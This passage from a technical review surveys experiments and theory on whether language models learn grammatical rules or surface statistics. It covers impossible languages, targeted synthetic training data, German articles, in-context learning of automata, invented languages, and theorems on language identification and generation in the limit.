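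*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) repeats Bowers's objection that randomly shuffled words have no structure and so aren't a language, possible or impossible. It attributes the remaining differences to the computational complexity of the altered versions. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of impossible languages arbitrary, because nothing quantifies how much more impossible one is than another. In a 2025 reply cited in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Hunter objects that Kallini and colleagues did not compare impossible languages with languages based on phrase structure. With the verb endings, for example, a rule that puts the ending zero words after the verb describes the normal version just as well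 as a rule about phrases does.

Later experiments have given mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) and *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the comparison to other languages, and the second concludes that the models lack the biases of human learners. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) reviews this work. In some experiments, models could usually tell a real language from altered versions of it, but some real languages were harder to learn than altered versions of others. In other experiments, models mostly failed to tell real languages from altered ones.

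Even reversed English has produced conflicting results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that the smallest GPT-2 design reached a final loss of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text. This difference is much larger than the one Kallini and colleagues found, but it comes from only one training run on each kind of text. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffled text was harder for models than natural text, but another altered version was slightly easier.

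Model size also seems to matter. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that in larger models the difference in perplexity grows for random shuffles but shrinks for reversed text and displaced endings, to less than 3% in a 14-billion-parameter model. We would expect this if larger models got better at learning any consistent rule. They also get better at using normal word order, so their perplexity rises more when a random shuffle destroys it.

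The two sides draw different conclusions even where they agree on the results. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that success on some impossible languages is enough to rule out language models as models of human learning. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which shares authors with the original study, replies that people did much the same in a 2003 experiment, where volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. The critics cite the same experiment as evidence that the brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether the relevant measure is how well people learn a rule or which parts of the brain they use.

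Kallini and colleagues' results are good evidence against the original claim that models learn all languages equally well, at least for models of GPT-2's size. They are much weaker evidence that the models prefer human-like grammar, since a preference for short-range patterns would explain most of the results.

### Adding a construction to the corpus

If a model fails a grammar test, the construction may have been too rare in its training text. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested this by adding examples to the training text. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design with 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of minimal pairs. On nine of the sets, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentence in more than half of the pairs.

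For each of the nine constructions, the researchers replaced 1% of the web text with synthetic documents and trained a new model. A large language model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote the documents in many genres, and each document had to include a sentence that followed a grammatical template. The million synthetic tokens contained only about 3,000 such sentences. A control model received 1% synthetic text without a target construction. The last column of the table gives the highest score among those of the ten models that did not train on that construction.

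| Minimal-pair test | Web text only | Untargeted 1% | Targeted 1% | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" in a sentence with "only" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% | 45.4% |
| "Each" or "every" with "there" | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% | 23.4% |
| "Who" or "that" before a distant gap | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% | 33.3% |
| "Ever" in a question | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% | 38.3% |
| "It's herself that ..." | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% | 50.8% |
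| Questions about part of a subject clause | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% | 49.5% |
| Echo questions ("You saw what film?") | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% | 55.9% |
| Questions about one of two joined clauses | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% | 56.2% |
| Reflexive pronoun after a relative clause | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% | 51.9% |

Eight of the nine scores improved, and in each case the targeted model did better than all others. But two of the eight were still below 50%, and two more were barely above it. Scores also varied a lot between models that had no direct training on a construction. For example, the score for "ever" with "only" more than doubled in a model whose synthetic text was about "each" and "there". The smaller gains are therefore uncertain, especially the one for questions about part of a subject clause, where a model trained on questions with "ever" did almost as well.

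Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that missing data was the main cause of the eight failures. The larger gains show that a small transformer can learn these preferences from few examples. For "It's herself that ...", training on only 30 example sentences, each seen 20 times, raised the score to 72.3%. The targeted model scored 78.9%, compared with 49.6% for Llama-3 70B, which had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

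However, the synthetic sentences followed templates written for the tests, so the model may have learned only a specific word pattern and not the grammatical rule. For example, one test pair contrasts the correct "It's herself that Karen blamed" with the incorrect "It's herself that blamed Karen". In ordinary text, a verb often follows "that" in such sentences, which may explain why the first model tended to choose the incorrect one. The synthetic template always puts a noun phrase after "herself that", so a model could pass by learning this sequence without learning which noun a reflexive pronoun refers to.

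The other reflexive test somewhat supports this explanation. It uses sentences such as "The woman who met the boys blamed herself", where "themselves" would be wrong although "boys" is closer. The model trained on "It's herself that ..." scored only 49.9% on it, so whatever it had learned didn't carry over. Even training on this construction didn't help, at any of the three amounts of synthetic text that Renduchintala and Bhatia tried. They suggest that the distance and the misleading noun nearby make the construction especially hard.

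A better test of the rule would be to train a model on one template and test it on another that depends on the same rule. Generated text would also help, for example by showing which pronoun a model writes after the prompt "The woman who met the boys blamed".

### German articles

A high score on ordinary sentences can also hide how a model reaches its answers. German has six singular forms of "the", and the choice depends on the noun's gender and its case, which marks its role in the sentence.

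| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

A model could choose an article by identifying the noun's gender and case, or by memorising which articles tend to occur with which nouns and phrases. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in six models, including a German version of GPT-2. They calculated how a model's parameters would have to change for it to prefer a different article, rather than using generated text or ordinary minimal pairs.

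For example, they took sentences with a masculine noun in the nominative and worked out which changes to the model would make it replace "der" with "die". They combined the results from many sentences into a single change, applied it to the model, and measured the probabilities of articles in other settings. If the model used a strict rule, the change should have had little effect on other combinations of gender and case. But the changes often affected unrelated combinations, and changes aimed at different combinations involved many of the same parameters.

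Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. Their results fit that explanation better than a pure rule, but a model could also use a rule and then output "die" through the same parameters in every setting. Changing those parameters would affect every setting where "die" is possible, even if the model had identified the gender and case correctly.

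The evidence is also weaker for GPT-style models. They predict an article before the noun appears, so Drechsel and colleagues added a classifier that uses the words on both sides of the article. The measurements were less stable with it. A generation probe could avoid the classifier by introducing an invented noun with "der" as the subject of a sentence, then checking whether the model writes "den" when the noun becomes the object.

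## Rules given only in the prompt

Besides a single invented noun, a researcher can put a whole new source in the prompt, either as sample strings or as a description of the rules. The model's parameters stay fixed, and it has to continue the text using what it can work out from the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

If the source is new, the model can't have memorised its strings during training. It can still copy from the prompt, and it can only use the prompt in ways it learned in training.

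### A prompt from a two-state source

Suppose a source has two states, "free" and "owing". In the free state, it either writes *a* and stays free or writes *b* and moves to the owing state, with equal probability. In the owing state, it has to write *b*, which returns it to the free state. The letter *b* therefore always comes in runs of even length. The prompt contains three finished strings and the start of a fourth:

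- a b b a
- a b b b b a
- a a b b a
- a b b b b b …

The fourth string has five *b*s so far, so the next letter must be another *b*. The table shows what three methods predict from the finished strings.

| Method | Next is *a* | Next is *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Copy what followed the longest matching run | 100% | 0% |
| Count pairs | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Infer the states | 0% | 100% |

The longest matching run is "b b b b" in the second string, where *a* comes next, so copying breaks the rule. *b* follows *b* in five of eight cases, so counting pairs gives *b* a probability of 62.5%. Counting longer runs doesn't help. After three *b*s the two letters are equally common, and after four the next letter is always *a*. Any method that looks back a fixed distance will fail on a long enough run, because the letters within that distance are all *b* whether the run's length is odd or even.

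Greedy decoding would hide this failure. With these counts, the pair-counter's most probable letter after *b* is always *b*, which is legal in both states, and after *a* either letter is legal, so it would score 100% for valid next letters. A researcher has to compare probabilities or use pure sampling to see the difference.

Three strings don't prove the rule, so a model would infer the two-state explanation only if its training had led it to assign such sources a high probability.

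### Counting pairs in a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. The state is therefore visible in the text, and counting pairs of adjacent tokens is close to the best possible way to estimate the probabilities. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from such chains, mostly with two or three different tokens. Each sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from that sequence.

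If a token has occurred N times with another token after it, and token j came next in c of those cases, the estimate for j is:

(c + 1) / (N + k)

Here k is the number of different tokens. The additions are there because every set of probabilities is equally likely before any text is seen. With five cases out of eight and two tokens, the estimate is 6/10, or 60%.

The models learned this in stages. At first they gave every token the same probability. They soon began to predict each token according to how often it had occurred in the sequence, then improved very little for a long time. Finally, their predictions shifted quite suddenly to match those given by counts of token pairs, and their loss came close to the best possible.

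The single-token stage seems to have slowed the models' learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where single-token frequencies carried no useful information, the models learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

The counting takes two layers of attention. Suppose the sequence so far is 2 1 3 2 3 1 2, and the model has to predict what follows the final 2:

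1. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it, so it now carries information about the previous token as well as its own.
2. In the second layer, the final 2 attends to every position whose previous token was a 2. These positions contain a 1 and a 3.
3. The model averages what it finds there, so 1 and 3 each get about half of the probability.

This is a version of the induction heads described earlier, but it averages over all the matches instead of copying from one. Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this calculation, and the attention patterns in their trained models matched it. A one-layer model never reached the pair-counting stage. Edelman and colleagues also tried sources where the next token depends on the previous two. Models with three attention heads per layer went through stages of counting single tokens, then pairs, then triples,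 but models with one head per layer never did better than counting pairs.

Attention patterns alone would be weak evidence for this mechanism, as they were for the claim about dynamic programming in grammar-trained models. The evidence is stronger here because the models' probabilities also closely match the predicted ones, and one-layer models fail, as we would expect if the calculation needs two layers.

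*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the study by Edelman and colleagues assumes unlimited training data and doesn't test how well the models cope with a different distribution of chains. The amount of data matters because a model trained on a small, fixed set of chains could memorise them and use the prompt only to identify which chain generated it. The second objection is less convincing, since Edelman and colleagues did test models on the original distribution after training them on others.

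### Random automata

In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) used sources whose state is not always visible. They generated random automata with 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 symbols. The street-map tests also used automata as sources. Each state allowed one to four symbols, all equally likely. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the test prompts came from automata that were not in the training set.

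The comparison covered ten designs, including transformers, LSTMs and newer recurrent models such as Mamba, trained on between 150 and 40,000 prompts. It also included two methods that use only the current prompt. One was an n-gram model that falls back on shorter runs of tokens when it has no match for a longer one. The other was the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard way to estimate hidden states and the probabilities of moving between them.

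Transformers clearly outperformed the other designs, both in how often their most probable next symbol was legal and in how close their probabilities were to the true ones. Most of the other designs did worse than the n-gram model and Baum–Welch unless they had a very large training set. No design did well with a single layer. Adding layers kept improving the transformers, while the others began to overfit.

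Transformers' advantage was much less obvious on a simpler recall task, where all but one of the designs succeeded after training on 5,000 examples. So the choice of source can determine whether a generation probe finds any difference between designs.

Akyürek and colleagues then asked how the transformers did it. They compared probabilities using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no symbol in common. In the two-state example, the pair-counter's distance from the true probabilities is 0.375. The table shows the average distances for a 12-layer transformer trained on 2,500 prompts.

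| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| Small network given only n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| Counts of three-symbol runs | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

The small network received the frequency of each symbol overall, after the most recent symbol, and after the two most recent symbols, and it learned how to weight these frequencies. A two-layer transformer was closer to counts of pairs (a distance of 0.20) than to counts of three-symbol runs (0.25).

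The attention patterns agree with these results. In an eight-layer transformer, heads in the second and third layers attended to the previous symbol. A head in the fifth layer then attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the same two symbols. If the model were inferring states, we might expect this head to favor places where the automaton had been in the same state, but it did not.

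This is good evidence that the transformers count runs of symbols, but it doesn't show that they do nothing else. The distances cover only the first 100 symbols of each prompt, or about four strings. That is too little text to reliably infer up to 12 states, so we should expect a large distance from the true probabilities. Baum–Welch is also an imperfect stand-in for a model that infers states, because it starts with no information about which automata are likely. The transformer and the small network could both have learned this in training, which may partly explain why they agree so well.

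Akyürek and colleagues also found some evidence of states in the models' activations. A probing classifier could predict from the activations whether two positions in a prompt had the same underlying state, and it was more accurate for transformers than for the other designs. However, the last few symbols may often narrow down the state, so a classifier given only those symbols would be a useful baseline, like the summary of moves without flips in the Othello work.

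### Whether counting in the prompt is a surface statistic

The pair counts are surface statistics of the prompt, since they record how often short runs occur in it. But the models can't have got them from the training text, because pair frequencies averaged over all the training chains would be of very little use for predicting a new chain. In training, the models learned to find earlier occurrences of the current token and see what came next. This procedure also works on new chains, so it counts as an abstraction.

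It's a fairly limited abstraction, though. It treats all sources alike and captures only the structure that shows up in short runs. For a Markov chain, that is all the structure there is, so experiments with ordinary Markov chains can't show whether a model would infer a hidden state if it needed to. With random automata, inferring states would help, but counting runs of three works well enough that the two methods are hard to tell apart. A source like the one with even runs of *b* would separate them much better, provided the test included runs of *b* longer than any in the prompt's finished strings.

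### Invented languages described in English

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of an invented language instead of sample strings. The title refers to a popular view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine text without regard to its meaning. The researchers tested a strong version of this view, which holds that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, can explain everything a model writes. They therefore designed rules whose correct output would be very unlikely based on such patterns alone.

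They tested Qwen3-32B with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning, as well as OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3-70B and a GPT-4 model (GPT-4o in the text, but the older GPT-4 in the table of models). Llama was the only base model, with no further training to follow instructions. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule at a temperature of 0.7. The rules belong to three groups.

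**Stories in rare letter pairs.** One prompt contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "QJ" and "VX", and an instruction to write a story in a language built from them. A second prompt contained the same list, with an instruction to write the story in English instead. In the GPT-4 model's output, the listed pairs made up a median of 57% of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 0.2% after the second. The list alone therefore did not make the model use the pairs. For Llama, the medians were 0.04% and zero, and the difference was not statistically significant.

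**Extra verbs.** The models had to add an irrelevant verb to every clause and mark it with "-qw". When the prompt described the verb only as irrelevant, the models tended to choose one very close in meaning to the real verb, with a median similarity of about 0.9. When the prompt specified that the two verbs should be unrelated, the median fell to between 0.17 and 0.34, depending on the model.

**Translation.** The hardest rule uses digits and punctuation. A 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes it female and 4 makes it possessive, so "her" is 354. A father is 7, a mother is 75, and 6 marks possession for nouns, so "mother's" is 756. A cat is 8, the verb "to be" is 9, and 5 also marks the past tense. An exclamation mark adds happiness, 0 replaces each space, and a dash ends the sentence. "Her mother's cat was happy" therefore becomes:

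354075608095!-

Qwen with thinking translated this sentence and a second one with a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct translations, where 1 is a perfect match. The next-best model scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Zimmerman and colleagues report that Qwen with thinking occasionally matched their answer keys exactly.

### Does success require meaning?

To rule out recall, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, or paraphrases of them. They found only one, in a few unrelated passages about embroidery files and email links. They also used an n-gram model built from the same corpora to continue 12 versions of the translation tasks. The n-gram model's most probable next token was part of the correct answer only once, and it was the wrong token for that position.

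These checks make it very unlikely that the models had seen the answers, although nobody outside the companies can search the full training data of GPT-4 or Qwen. In pilot tests, ChatGPT seemed to recall part of a rule weeks after the researchers first tried it. The searches also can't rule out that the models were trained on similar tasks. The largest corpus contained about 421,000 matches for "conlang" or "constructed language", so models have had plenty of opportunity to learn how invented languages are described.

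Copying from the prompt, one of the four explanations of valid output given at the start, is the main alternative for some of these results. A story made of rare letter pairs could consist largely of items copied from the list. The prompt determines whether the model copies them, but a request for a story "in English" is itself a familiar cue to write ordinary English. The score also doesn't measure whether the invented text has any grammar.

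Copying is also a problem for an easier translation task, between two invented languages that share names and verb stems. All the models' answers were closer to the correct translation than random strings were. But "Mary", "gjyqazk" and "qto" appear in both the original sentence and its correct translation, so a model that repeated the original would also beat random strings. The untranslated sentence would have been a better baseline.

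The extra verbs are harder to explain away. To choose an unrelated verb, a model has to use information about how verbs are related and act against its usual preference for related words. Counts of short word sequences would favor a related verb. The exact translations are stronger evidence, particularly in the digit language, where the answer shares no characters with the prompt. To translate exactly, a model has to combine several definitions correctly, such as using 4 for possession after a pronoun and 6 after a noun.

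The study makes a good case against the strong view it set out to test, but it is less clear that the models' success depended on meaning. A short program could translate into the digit language with a dictionary and some grammar rules, without any other information about mothers or cats. Zimmerman and colleagues use "meaning" in a limited sense, for behavior that the content of an instruction explains better than surface patterns do, and they don't claim that the models understand language as people do. The evidence supports them in that sense, but it would be just as accurate to say that some models can follow new rules.

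### Small and large models

The three studies don't directly compare small and large models. Edelman and Akyürek each trained small transformers for their tasks and gave them sample strings, while Zimmerman and colleagues gave descriptions to ready-made models. Zimmerman's group included GPT-2 in preliminary tests but report no scores for it, and they say their choice of models doesn't allow a controlled comparison of sizes.

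Some failures disappear as models grow, well before they reach the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Two layers are enough to count pairs, and a few more heads are enough to count triples. Failure to count short runs in a prompt is therefore a limit of very small transformers, not of GPT-2-scale models in general.

Larger models don't always follow described rules better. Llama-3-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but did much worse on the digit language, probably because of differences in training. With the same parameters, Qwen's median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 in thinking mode and no more than 0.06 without it. GPT-2 would probably fail this task, but its failure would be hard to interpret because it wasn't trained to follow instructions.

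None of the three studies shows whether a larger model would infer hidden states from sample strings instead of counting runs. The transformers that Akyürek and colleagues analysed had at most 12 layers, and the invented-language prompts state the rules, so the models don't have to infer them. All five ready-made models date from 2025 or earlier, so their failures on the digit language may not apply to current models. Giving the same sample strings to GPT-2-scale and current models would be a fairer comparison than describing the rules, because it wouldn't depend on whether a model had learned to follow instructions.

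## What theory says outputs can prove

A generator can produce valid, novel output without identifying the language its examples came from. Suppose a hidden language consists of all the positive multiples of some whole number, and a generator is given 12, 18 and 30. The hidden number must divide all three, so it is 1, 2, 3 or 6. If the generator prints only new multiples of 6, such as 24, 36 and 42, its output is valid and novel in all four cases, so we can't tell from the output which number is the hidden one. The generator would also pass the diversity test that Allen-Zhu and Li used on grammar models, because it never runs out of multiples of 6, even though it would leave out valid numbers such as 14 if the hidden number were 2.

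### Identifying a language from examples

Learning theorists call the harder task identification in the limit. A learner sees the strings of a language one at a time, in any order, and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on. It sees no examples of invalid strings, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are correct.

The learner can easily identify the multiples by always guessing the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far, which is 12 after the first example, 6 after the second and third, and 2 if 14 appears. This guess can fall only a limited number of times, so it eventually settles on the hidden number, although the learner may never have enough evidence to confirm that the guess is final.

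In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can do this for many other families of languages, including the family of all languages that finite automata can produce. A simple family from Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, shows why. One candidate is the set of all integers, and the others each contain every integer from some starting point upwards. An opponent chooses the examples:

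1. It lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". The learner must do so eventually, because that could be the language.
2. It adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards".
3. It repeats this with −2, −3 and so on.

The opponent eventually lists every integer, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

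Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which families avoid this problem. Roughly, each language needs a finite "tell-tale" set of its strings that no smaller candidate within that language also contains. For the even numbers, the number 2 is enough, since the multiples of 4 or 6 don't include it. For all integers, no finite set works, because some candidate always starts at or below the set's lowest number.

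Some have also used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of language, although Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what the theorem shows.

### Why generation is easier

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's set-up but changed the task so that the algorithm prints a string of its own after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it prints belongs to the language and has not yet appeared among the examples. This criterion is similar to that of McCoy and colleagues, who require both quality and novelty as evidence of abstraction.

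They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable family of infinite languages, meaning any family whose members can be put in a numbered list. This includes the families that no learner can identify. So even an endless supply of valid, novel strings doesn't prove that a generator has identified its source.

Generation is easier because the algorithm can often print only strings that all the remaining candidates share. In the integer example, once it has received 0, it can print any higher number without making a mistake, even though it never determines how far down the language goes.

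In some families, the remaining candidates share nothing except the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm goes through the candidates in order, considering one more at each step, and discards any that don't contain all the examples. They call a remaining candidate critical if every earlier remaining candidate contains it. The algorithm prints from the last critical candidate it has reached.

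Suppose the first six candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on up to the multiples of 6, in that order. After the examples 12, 18 and 30, the survivors are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The multiples of 3 are not critical, because the multiples of 2 come earlier and don't include 3 or 9. The multiples of 6 are critical because every earlier survivor contains them, so the algorithm prints multiples of 6 once it has reached the sixth candidate.

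The method works because only finitely many candidates come before the true language. Any of these that lacks part of the true language is ruled out once the examples include a string it doesn't contain. After all such candidates are ruled out, the true language is always critical, and every later critical candidate is a subset of it. The algorithm doesn't identify the true language, but it can safely generate strings from the last critical candidate.

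A more obvious method would be to keep the first candidate until an example rules it out, but valid examples alone can't rule out a candidate that is too broad. In the multiples example, this method would keep the multiples of 1 forever, since every example fits them, and it would print 7 and 11 even if the hidden number were 6.

### Validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm moves to smaller and smaller candidates, so it may end up printing only a tiny part of the true language. Researchers therefore need to test both validity and breadth, which is how much of the source a generator can produce. The recall score in the street-map tests serves a similar purpose. In the multiples example, a researcher could check whether the generator gives 14 any probability, which is better than waiting for 14 to appear in a sample because the decoding settings could exclude it.

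Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator could always have both validity and breadth. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that no next-token generator can have both for a family of languages that is impossible to identify. Under the paper's definition, a generator has both if the probability that it can produce all the unseen strings in the language and no others approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

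The basic idea of the proof is that such a generator would make identification possible. A learner can check whether a next-token generator could produce any given string, and could compare the results with the candidate languages. Without the breadth requirement, valid generation is possible for every countable family, and the chance of error can fall exponentially with the number of examples. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that validity and breadth are possible together for every countable family if the learner also sees examples of invalid strings, but most generation probes use models trained only on valid text.

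Charikar and Pabbaraju use a weaker requirement called exhaustive generation. After some point, the algorithm must be able to cover the rest of the language without seeing more examples, making only finitely many errors. This is impossible for the family of integers used above, but possible for some families that no learner can identify. In one such family, each language contains either all integers or all integers except one. An algorithm can ignore the examples and print 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. It makes at most one error and covers the whole language, but never determines whether a number is missing. Nearly perfect validity and full coverage therefore don't prove that a generator has identified its source.

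Other work measures breadth by degree. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the strings of the true language in order and ask what share of the first N the generator ever prints:

lower density = lim inf (as N → ∞) of (number of the first N strings that the generator prints) / N

The original algorithm's output can have a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei designed an algorithm that always reaches at least 1/8, and *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2. No generator can guarantee more, even if it knows the language from the start, because an opponent can take half the strings by always listing the earliest one that neither side has used. A generator that never identifies the language can therefore match the best density guarantee available to one that knows it.

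This result is compatible with the one by Kalavasis and colleagues because density counts everything the generator outputs while new examples keep arriving. Kleinberg and Wei also studied the language an algorithm generates from at each step, and found that for some families of languages, the best an algorithm can do is switch forever between the full language and very small parts of it. A trained model receives no further examples, so the range of strings it can produce at one checkpoint is usually more relevant to a generation probe than density over an endless sequence.

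A generator with good average coverage can still miss large parts of a language. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some families, every generator that eventually becomes valid must leave arbitrarily large regions of the language almost empty. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) finds that one generator can achieve the best possible local coverage for every candidate when strings lie along a single line, but when they vary along two or more dimensions, the best coverage of one candidate may require worse coverage of another. These results are a good reason to report a generation probe's coverage separately for different lengths, depths of nesting or constructions.

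### Correct output from a shortcut

A model whose output covers the whole source may still not follow the procedure the researcher has in mind. An automaton updates its state after every token, so the obvious way to follow it through 100 tokens takes 100 sequential steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers with far fewer layers than that can get the same answers. It calls a solution a shortcut if the number of layers grows much more slowly than the input length.

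The simplest example is parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A step-by-step solution stores one bit and flips it at every 1. A transformer can instead use attention to add up all the 1s at once, then look up whether the total is odd.

Another shortcut combines the effects of neighbouring tokens. In parity, each token either flips the state or leaves it alone, and two flips cancel out. The first layer can compute the combined effect of each pair of tokens, the next can do the same for groups of four, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 tokens, because 2^7 = 128. Liu and colleagues proved that a shortcut of this kind exists for every finite automaton. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length, although the layers may need to be wider for longer inputs.

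They then trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, to output the state after each token in random 100-token sequences. For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. They trained the models on at most a million of at least 2^100 possible sequences, so the models can't have succeeded by memorising whole sequences. In a harder version, the models had to predict only partial information about the state, such as whether a counter was at zero. The best models still scored at least 99.6% on all five automata tested this way.

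The errors suggest that the parity models were counting. Ones made up half of the training tokens on average, and accuracy fell when test sequences contained a different proportion of ones, or a number of ones that was rare in training. We would expect this from a model that has memorised which of the common totals are odd but hasn't learned a rule for all numbers. An LSTM, which processes one token at a time, remained perfectly accurate. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know exactly which shortcuts their transformers learned. However, in a task about moving along a line with walls at both ends, some attention heads located the nearest wall, as in one of the paper's theoretical solutions.

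### What longer inputs can settle

Longer inputs can rule out some shortcuts. If a parity model has only memorised which totals up to 100 are odd, a sequence with 150 ones should expose that. Success would be good evidence against this explanation, but the model might still fail at 250. Longer inputs also can't distinguish a model that carries one bit from one that counts the ones and correctly divides by two, because both give the right answer at every length. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to examine the model's activations, and preferably change them.

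Failure on longer inputs is ambiguous too. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond the trained length, but their training had never included the position labels for the extra tokens. Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the positions during training so that it covered every label used in the test. This improved accuracy on longer sequences but left some errors, so unfamiliar labels explain only part of the failure.

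They then trained transformers whose attention favoured recent tokens to write out the intermediate states. These models remained perfectly accurate on the longer sequences. So a transformer can learn the step-by-step procedure, and failure at longer lengths may result from how it was trained. Writing out the states also lets a researcher check them directly in the generated text.

### Worst cases and actual experiments

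The theorems on identification and generation are a poor guide to how often a real model will fail. Most of them allow an opponent to withhold the most informative examples for an arbitrarily long time, and success "in the limit" has no deadline. In most experiments, by contrast, the training text is a random sample from a source whose probabilities the researcher knows.

Random examples can be informative because of what they leave out. Suppose 12, 18 and 30 are drawn at random from the hidden number's multiples up to 120, each equally likely. There are 20 multiples of 6 in that range, 40 of 3, 60 of 2 and 120 of 1. If 6, 3, 2 and 1 were equally likely to be the hidden number beforehand, the probability of 6 is now about 86%, because three multiples of 6 in a row would be an unlikely coincidence if the hidden number were smaller. After ten such draws, it would be about 99.9%. The learner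 would have no reason to draw this conclusion if an opponent had chosen the examples.

Randomness doesn't remove the problem altogether, because the impossibility result by Kalavasis and colleagues also applies to independent random samples. But that result is about a single method that must work for every distribution that gives each string in the language some probability, whereas the calculation above assumes the learner knows how the numbers are drawn.

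Their standard is also very strict. A generator fails if it gives any invalid string a nonzero probability, or any valid unseen string zero probability. A model that wrote invalid text once in a billion attempts would fail, though most researchers would consider its output excellent. Many experimental sources, including the bit strings and the main artificial grammars, are finite, so theorems about infinite languages don't apply to them directly.

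Comparing a model's whole distribution with the source is a much stronger test than checking whether its output is valid and novel. If the hidden number were 2, a generator that printed only multiples of 6 would assign 14 zero probability, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source would be infinite. But a comparison averaged over typical text gives little weight to rare inputs. The parity models were more than 99% accurate on new sequences from their training distribution, and their weakness became obvious only when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones or the length of the sequences.
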